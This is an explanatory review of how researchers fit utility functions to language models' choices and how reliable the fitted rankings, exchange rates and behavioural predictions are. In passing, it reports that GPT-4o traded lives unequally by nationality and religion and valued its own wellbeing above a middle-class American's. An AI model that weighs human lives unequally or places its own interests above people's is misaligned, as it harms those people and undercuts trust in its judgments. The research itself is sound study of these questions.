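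A model with several orderings does not necessarily have several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest US city by population, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two of its orderings, which have a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it could also affect preferences when a model is unsure what an outcome involves.

To check for overfitting, they held back all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. But four of the seven models appeared to have two to five orderings of the cities, so more orderings don't guarantee better predictions.

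### Other explanations for the violations

The test rejects a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise. Chawla and colleagues' claim that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity is true only under their narrow definition, which requires that kind of noise. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each option its own variance, so it can violate the condition.

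Suppose the utilities of A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 16, 0.25 and 0.25. The model then chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 92% of the time, but A over C only 69% of the time. The options still have a single ordering, and the violation of strong stochastic transitivity arises because A's utility varies so widely.

Correlated noise has the same effect, and overlapping options are likely to produce it. In the earlier example, a model picks Rome plus a euro over Rome 95% of the time and splits evenly between Rome and Paris. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick Rome plus a euro over Paris at least 95% of the time, but it does so only 52% of the time. A study with many such options could find large violations even if the model's values were orderly.

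The Moral Machine items overlap in this way. Each combines a type of person with a crossing signal, so the same athlete can appear once crossing legally and once illegally. The signal might determine the choice between those two items but barely affect a choice between the athlete and an old woman. This may partly explain why the excess is largest for this task. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the jokes and cities also show violations even though they don't share components.

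A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time, is harder to explain with noise. In a Thurstone model with normal noise, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances and correlations, so no such model fits the cycle. The GPT-OSS 20B example with the athlete, the executive and the old woman is such a cycle, so it is stronger evidence than an ordinary violation.

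However, a simpler cause may be the model's bias towards certain letters. Chawla and colleagues label the items with random letters to reduce label bias, but their published algorithm draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every repetition. A model that favours some letters would then favour one item of the pair regardless of content. If three items were equally good and this bias favoured x over y, y over z and z over x by 1 nat each, each favoured item would win 73% of the time and the three results would form a cycle. Splitting the data by prompt and order doesn't solve the problem, because the letters stay the same within each part. Drawing new letters for every question would solve it.

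The component counts also leave much of the evidence unexplained. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture has only about one ordering, yet the transitivity test shows an excess in all nine. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess is 7.7 points. One ordering with occasional coin flips can't produce any true violation, so the excess must have another cause. The fitting method may have missed an ordering, since it works poorly on simulated data when coin flips dominate. Unequal variances, correlated noise and letter bias are also possible causes.

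Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple orderings without modelling the correlations. A useful next step would be to compare their mixture with a single ordering that has separate variances and correlations. Until then, their results show that a model with one utility per option and the standard noise misses real structure in the choices, but they don't show that this structure consists of several orderings.

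### Do stated prices fit one utility function?

Another way to test a utility is to ask for the same quantity with two types of question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford and colleagues gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the highest price the person would pay for an item. Others presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

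A model's answers to related questions should be consistent. Suppose it gives $400 and $460 as the most a person would pay for two flights that cost $350 and $380. The surpluses are $50 and $80, so when asked how much the second flight's price would have to rise to make the person indifferent between the two, the model should answer $30.

Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times per model, divided the questions into nine groups, and fitted the dollar values that best reproduced the average answers in each group. Five models failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments but 19% to 45% for hotels.

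Hotels may look worse partly because the design gives their fits fewer free values per answer. A fit for hotels has three free values to account for 23 average answers, while a fit for flights has 19 to account for 38. A fit with more free values per answer can match inconsistent answers more closely. The same is true of utilities fitted to sparse pairwise choices.

The two types of question gave significantly different answers in 42% to 88% of direct comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the answers clearly favoured opposite offers. Ford and colleagues also compared the answer to a direct question about two offers with the sum of the answers along a chain of intermediate offers. The direct answer and the sum disagreed less often, in 6% to 69% of cases. In a small extra test with four chains, splitting the same change into 8 or 16 steps gave larger errors than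 splitting it into two. Researchers who build a scale from many small differences, such as successive amounts of money, should therefore also compare the two ends of the scale directly.

The study tested only stated prices, so models whose prices conflict may still make consistent choices. It also used one wording for each type of question, so it didn't test paraphrases. It does show that a value measured with one type of question may not hold for another, even when both answers are in dollars.

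### Inserting paraphrases

None of these studies puts two wordings of the same outcome on one list to see how the fitted utilities change. A researcher could test this by fitting utilities to the original list, writing a second wording for a random sample of outcomes, asking the model about the new wordings, and refitting. Making the utilities of the original wordings sum to zero in both fits would keep the zero point fixed. With 50 new wordings, each compared twenty times with each of 30 reference outcomes, the test would take 30,000 answers, about a sixth of the number that Mazeika and colleagues collected from each model.

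The researcher should report the largest change in any original option's utility, the share of original pairs that changed order, and the changes in rank of the outcomes the study discusses. Some change is inevitable because new answers bring new sampling error. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per option, the largest of 500 changes will be about 0.3 nats by chance. As a control, the researcher should collect the same number of extra answers on the original wordings and refit. Only changes larger than those in the control are evidence that the fitted utilities are unreliable.

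A researcher can do part of the test without collecting new answers, because an exact clone affects the other utilities in the same way as extra weight on the original option. The researcher doubles the weight of each outcome in turn, refits, and records which pairs change order. In the example with three orderings, doubling the weight of C moves A above B. This method can identify rankings that depend on the make-up of the list, but detecting wording effects requires real paraphrases.

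The paraphrases can also be used to estimate τ. If τ is 0.28 nats, as in the earlier example, and each outcome has only one wording, phrasing alone will put two equally valuable outcomes more than 0.78 nats apart 5% of the time.

#### Transitivity and fit

Researchers should test transitivity separately for triads of distinct outcomes and for triads that contain near-duplicates. Violations that occur only with near-duplicates suggest correlated noise, which a nested logit can represent. Majority cycles among distinct outcomes are more serious because they suggest that no single ranking describes the choices. Running the test on data simulated from the fitted model would also show whether the baseline curve used by Chawla and colleagues causes false alarms, since that curve is an approximation that works best when the utilities are close together.

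A more general test of fit comes from Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*. They fit the utilities to half of the answers and compare the predictions with the other half. If an option wins w of k comparisons in the second half, and the predicted probability is F, that pair contributes

$$\frac{w(w-1)}{k(k-1)} - 2F\frac{w}{k} + F^2.$$

On average, this statistic equals the squared difference between the true probability and the prediction, with no contribution from sampling error. If the predicted probability of choosing Rome plus a euro over Rome is 80%, and Rome plus a euro wins 19 times out of 20, the statistic is 0.90 − 1.52 + 0.64 = 0.02. The researcher sums the statistic over all pairs and compares the total with totals from data simulated from the utility model.

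Makur and Singh applied the test to human votes on a leaderboard of chatbots. The total exceeded the threshold in about 10% of random splits of the data when they included a few chatbots, and in about 60% when they included 21. A formula that fits choices among a few options can therefore fail when there are more.

The test assumes that the researcher chose the pairs without looking at earlier answers, so the adaptive procedure in *Utility Engineering* would need a separate random sample. A few pairs of paraphrases contribute little to the total, so they should have their own. Like the test of strong stochastic transitivity, this test assumes identical, independent noise. A poor result shows that the formula is wrong but not what is wrong with it, and the ranking may still be sound.

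#### Holding out outcomes

Splitting the data by outcome prevents the leakage described earlier. A stricter check is to hold out every choice that involves one wording of an outcome, estimate the outcome's utility from its other wordings, and use that estimate to predict those choices. If the predictions are much worse than for ordinary held-out pairs, the fitted utilities reflect the wordings more than the outcomes.

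Researchers can hold out whole outcomes if they predict utilities from something other than past choices. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, predict the utility of each outcome with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations. A fair test of such a probe keeps every wording of a test outcome out of the training data. Otherwise the probe may score well only because it was trained on a paraphrase of that outcome.

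### When to withhold a ranking

Before collecting data, researchers should write down which comparisons they will report, such as whether a model values one group's lives above another's. They should not report which of two outcomes ranks higher if reasonable paraphrases or a change of weights reverses the order and the control does not. If the order holds but the gap is smaller than phrasing and sampling error could produce, they should report a tie.

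Researchers should not publish a ranking of outcomes if the model's majority choices among them form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) that persists in fresh answers, with the options in both orders and under new labels. The pairwise percentages are still worth publishing. A failed test of strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker reason to withhold the ranking, because unequal variances can cause the failure without changing the order. A failure does mean that the gaps between utilities in a standard Bradley-Terry fit should not be treated as exact.

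A complete ranking of 500 outcomes will almost never pass a reliability test. If their utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, neighbours in the middle of the list are about 0.005 apart, far less than any plausible wording effect. If wording effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.3 and each outcome has one wording, two outcomes must be about 0.83 apart before phrasing is unlikely to explain their order. About 95% of the outcomes fall between −2 and 2, a range that fits roughly five tiers of that width, and outcomes near a boundary could belong to either tier.

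## From utilities to exchange rates and behaviour

Researchers also use fitted utilities to make claims about how much of one thing a model would give up for another, and about how it will behave when nobody is asking it to compare outcomes. These claims are bolder and need more support than a good fit to the model's choices.

### Computing an exchange rate

Mazeika and colleagues pick a set of goods, such as lives saved in different countries, and a set of amounts. Each outcome has the form "N units of X" and gets a fitted utility in the usual way. For each good they then fit the curve

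$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Here b is the utility of one unit, and the slope a determines how quickly utility rises with the number of units. With a slope of 0.2, going from 1 life to 10 adds 0.46, and so does going from 10 to 100.

An exchange rate compares two amounts with equal utility. Setting the curves for two goods equal and solving for $N_2$ gives

$$N_2 = \exp\left(\frac{a_1 \ln N_1 + b_1 - b_2}{a_2}\right), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{N_2}{N_1} = \exp\left(\frac{b_1-b_2}{a}\right)$$

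when both slopes equal a. With a = 0.2 and a gap of 0.46 between the intercepts, one unit of the first good is worth 10 units of the second. If the slopes differ, there is no single rate. Raise the first slope to 0.25, and one unit is still worth 10, but 100 units are worth about 3,160, or 32 each.

Mazeika and colleagues combine conversions in both directions, so that the rates are reciprocal, and express all rates relative to one good. They drop a good if the mean squared error of its curve exceeds 0.05. This cutoff still allows a typical error of 0.22, which at a slope of 0.2 corresponds to a threefold change in the amount, although these errors partly cancel across amounts. A good whose utility hardly changes with the amount also passes the cutoff, because a nearly flat line fits it well. Dividing by its very small slope then produces a very large rate.

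In the best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. They also report that it would trade about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These results describe one model, GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

An exchange rate of ten to one can come from mild preferences. If the slope is 0.2, a Thurstone model with unit variances predicts that the model picks one life in Japan over one in the United States only 63% of the time. With a slope of 1, the same 63% would imply a rate of 1.6. A large rate can therefore mean that the model values two groups very differently, or that its choices depend little on the number of lives.

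### How small errors become large ratios

Dividing by the slope also magnifies wording effects. Suppose the phrasing of one good raises its utility by 0.3. With a slope of 0.2 in both goods, this multiplies the exchange rate by $e^{0.3/0.2}$, or about 4.5. With a slope of 0.5 the factor is 1.8, and with a slope of 0.1 it is 20. An error in the slope also changes the rate. If the gap between the intercepts is 0.46, a slope of 0.25 gives a rate of 6 and a slope of 0.15 gives 21.

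Listing more amounts of a good does not remove the wording effect. All the amounts usually share a template, so its phrasing shifts the whole curve and changes b. A close fit to the log curve does not rule out this shift, because a shifted curve fits just as well.

A shared template helps when comparing countries. If every option reads "N people from X are saved", any effect of "are saved" applies to both countries and cancels. Effects of phrasing that are specific to one country remain. For example, "people from the United States" and "Americans" might have different connotations, with no equivalent difference for Japan.

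If these remaining effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 for each country and the slope is 0.2, the 95% range for a measured rate of 10 runs from about 0.2 to 640. Knowing the rate within a factor of two would require a standard deviation of about 0.05. Achieving this by averaging over templates would take 36 of them, assuming their effects are independent.

### Amounts of one good as overlapping options

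The options "10 lives" and "100 lives" overlap because the larger amount includes the smaller. A model can choose between them by comparing two numbers, and may take the larger almost every time, much as it would choose a trip plus one euro over the same trip alone. To compare 10 lives in one country with 100 in another, it must also weigh the countries. Choices between amounts of the same good may therefore be more decisive than choices between different goods, even when the difference in utility is the same.

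The nested logit can represent this. Put each good in its own nest, so that the log-odds within a good are the utility difference divided by λ. Suppose there are G goods with equal slopes and the same number of amounts each, we ask about all pairs equally often, and the gaps are small. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit then preserves the average gap between goods but stretches every slope by the factor

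$$c = \frac{G-1+1/\lambda}{G}.$$

With λ = 0.5, c is 1.5 for two goods and 1.09 for eleven. The effect on the exchange rate is

$$\ln R_{\text{fit}} = \frac{1}{c}\ln R + \left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)\ln R_{\text{list}},$$

where R is the true rate and $R_{\text{list}}$ is the ratio of the typical amounts on the list (their geometric means). The fitted rate moves from the true rate towards the ratio that the researcher happened to choose.

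If both goods have the same amounts, $R_{\text{list}}$ is 1 and the fit understates the difference between them. A true rate of 10 becomes 4.6 with two goods and 8.3 with eleven. So overlap between amounts probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o's rates between countries were so large.

The bias can be worse when the amounts differ. Suppose a model values a life at \$100,000, but the typical amounts on the list are 10 lives and \$1,000, a ratio of \$100 per life. With c = 1.5, the fitted rate is \$10,000 per life. There is no bias if the model values the typical amounts equally.

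The researcher can also avoid the bias by finding the point of indifference directly, varying the amounts until choices between the two goods split evenly. The model's greater decisiveness between amounts of the same good doesn't affect these choices, and this method doesn't need the log curve. In a fit to many pairs, leaving out comparisons within a good also avoids the bias, because choices between goods are enough to estimate the slopes.

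The direct method is also a simple way to check a published rate. If the rate is 1 life in Japan to 10 in the United States, a model offered that choice should pick each option about half the time. The check needs many answers when the slope is low. At a slope of 0.2, even 1,000 answers leave a standard error equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 in the rate.

### Evidence from newer models

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated parts of this work, including the comparisons of lives saved by nationality and by religion. The utilities predicted, on average, 93% of held-out choices for nationality and 99% for religion. GPT-4o is therefore not the only model that ranks such groups consistently, but the accuracy doesn't show how large the exchange rates are.

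In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik and colleagues tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on every pair from a list of 50 outcomes. They asked the question both on its own and within four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The models could reason before choosing.

The outcomes kept roughly the same order across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For outcomes about human life, such as averting one death in each of seven world regions, the correlation between the two least similar settings averaged 0.71. In the school essay setting, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting a death for six of the seven regions, compared with none in the bare question setting.

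Trhlik and colleagues also report exchange rates. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. However, they define a rate as one utility divided by another, with "no change" set to zero. Suppose a life has a utility of 2 and a million dollars has a utility of 1. The ratio is 2, but two million dollars need not be worth a life. If utility rises with the natural log of money at a slope of 0.2, going from a utility of 1 to 2 would take 148 times as much money. We therefore can't infer from the factor of 2.47 how far GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate would move. Sampling error also widens the range between the largest and smallest of five estimates, and two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

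### Does a preferred outcome motivate a model?

If utilities act as goals, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models. They used the 28 fits described earlier, which average 94.4% held-out accuracy and cover religions, animal species, countries and policies.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two texts in both orders without seeing the promise. The experiment used 8,400 pairs of prompts.

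| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the text with the change |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the high-ranked outcomes is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is probably small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Directly asking the models to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the difference.

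Zhou and Ackerman found that even highly ranked outcomes brought no improvement over offering nothing. This counts against the objection that the model had a reason to do well in both cases because lives saved are good whichever group they belong to. Harmful outcomes lowered quality under the same kind of promise, which suggests that the models believed in the sponsor, although safety training may cause models to respond to harmful text whether or not they believe it. An appeal for effort is also an instruction, and models can follow instructions without having preferences.

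The experiment therefore shows that a fit can predict choices very well and still fail to predict effort, though the utilities may still be relevant to other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A ranking may therefore influence a model's recommendations without influencing its effort.

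### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared what models say about a principle with what they choose in a scenario. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then had the models choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. They used 23 principles, with ten paraphrases of each general question and several scenarios. Their measure is

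$$D = |P(\text{principle} \mid \text{scenario}) - P(\text{principle})|,$$

the change in how often a model's answers follow the principle. It averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of this is noise that doesn't average out, because D can't be negative. If a model followed a principle half the time in both formats and the researchers had ten answers from each, D would still average about 0.18. The question also changes in some scenarios. A model can accept sacrificing one person to save five and reject sacrificing two without contradicting itself. The choice between "she" and "he" has no neutral answer, so a model can't express a preference for avoiding stereotypes.

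Gu and colleagues call a model's choices in scenarios revealed preferences, but these choices are answers to hypothetical questions. Wang and colleagues, who made models carry out the tasks they picked, would call them stated preferences. Gu and colleagues' comparison shows that a model's answers to general questions are a poor guide to its choices in particular scenarios, but it doesn't show which of the two better predicts the model's actions.

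### Separating preferences from errors

A choice can also depart from a model's preferences by mistake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Abels and colleagues, estimates preferences and errors together. For a single decision, the rule with lapses described earlier gives

$$P(i \mid M) = (1-\varepsilon)\frac{e^{\beta U_i}}{\sum_{j \in M} e^{\beta U_j}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|M|},$$

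where ε is the share of random lapses, |M| is the number of options, and β measures how closely the other choices follow utility. With lapses in 10% of choices, no option in a pair can win more than 95% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry fit to that pair can't show a gap above 2.9 nats. Lapses flatten large differences but leave an even split where it is.

The utility depends on the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. Abels and colleagues estimated the weights of these four terms from the fifteen economic instruments described earlier, and again from three games. In one game, contributions reduce the contributor's payoff but benefit the pair. In another, contributions help prevent a loss. In the third, the players share a resource they can exhaust. For the games, the formula also allows for short-sighted planning, discounting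 of later rounds and a habit of repeating the last move.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models tested (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight in the instruments. In every game, the weight on the partner's payoffs was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games than in the instruments.

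Failures of planning can't explain the whole difference. Abels and colleagues used the instruments to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for, and the models still earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference might instead come from the situation. A prompt that describes a game may lead a model to play to win, and the tokens have no use outside the game. Parameters fitted in one game had some predictive value in the others, so the models' behaviour in the games was not purely random. A model's choices in similar situations seem to be better evidence of how it will act than its answers to a general questionnaire.

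### Hidden values or effects of the format?

The best argument for fitted utilities is that a model can easily answer direct questions with a learned disclaimer, such as denying that nationality matters. When each pair of options appears equally often in both orders, neither random answers nor a habit of choosing A can produce a consistent ranking of nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the ranking extends beyond single-letter answers. Even a slight preference could matter if a model makes millions of similar decisions.

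On the other hand, the choices may be consistent because the question is always the same. The country differences disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a neutral answer, and settings such as a school essay changed the ranking of outcomes about human life. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question was among the most unusual of their five settings, so it is not a neutral baseline. Asking about news also complicates the interpretation, because news that people in Switzerland have been saved from starvation implies that people there were starving. A model might therefore rank it low without placing a low value on Swiss lives.

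These arguments are compatible. A forced choice can expose a lean that a model would otherwise deny, while the format determines how large the lean appears and whether it affects anything else. The format matters more for some claims than for others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model ranks curing a disease above receiving \$10 (broad order) | Accurate predictions of held-out choices, and the same order in several settings |
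| It ranks lives in one country just above lives in another (close ranks) | Several wordings of each outcome, and a gap larger than phrasing and sampling error could produce |
| One life in Japan is worth ten in the United States (a ratio) | All of the above, a well-measured slope, and an even split when the model chooses between those amounts |
| The model will act to bring about the outcomes it prefers (conduct) | An experiment in which it acts, with a control showing that its behaviour could change |

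Consistency alone can't establish any of these claims about value. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* similarly points out that when a model judges a person's preferences, a utility function that fits every answer may still be the wrong one. To check a ratio, the easiest next step is usually to offer the model the exact trade that the fitted curves imply, in several wordings and with a neutral answer available.
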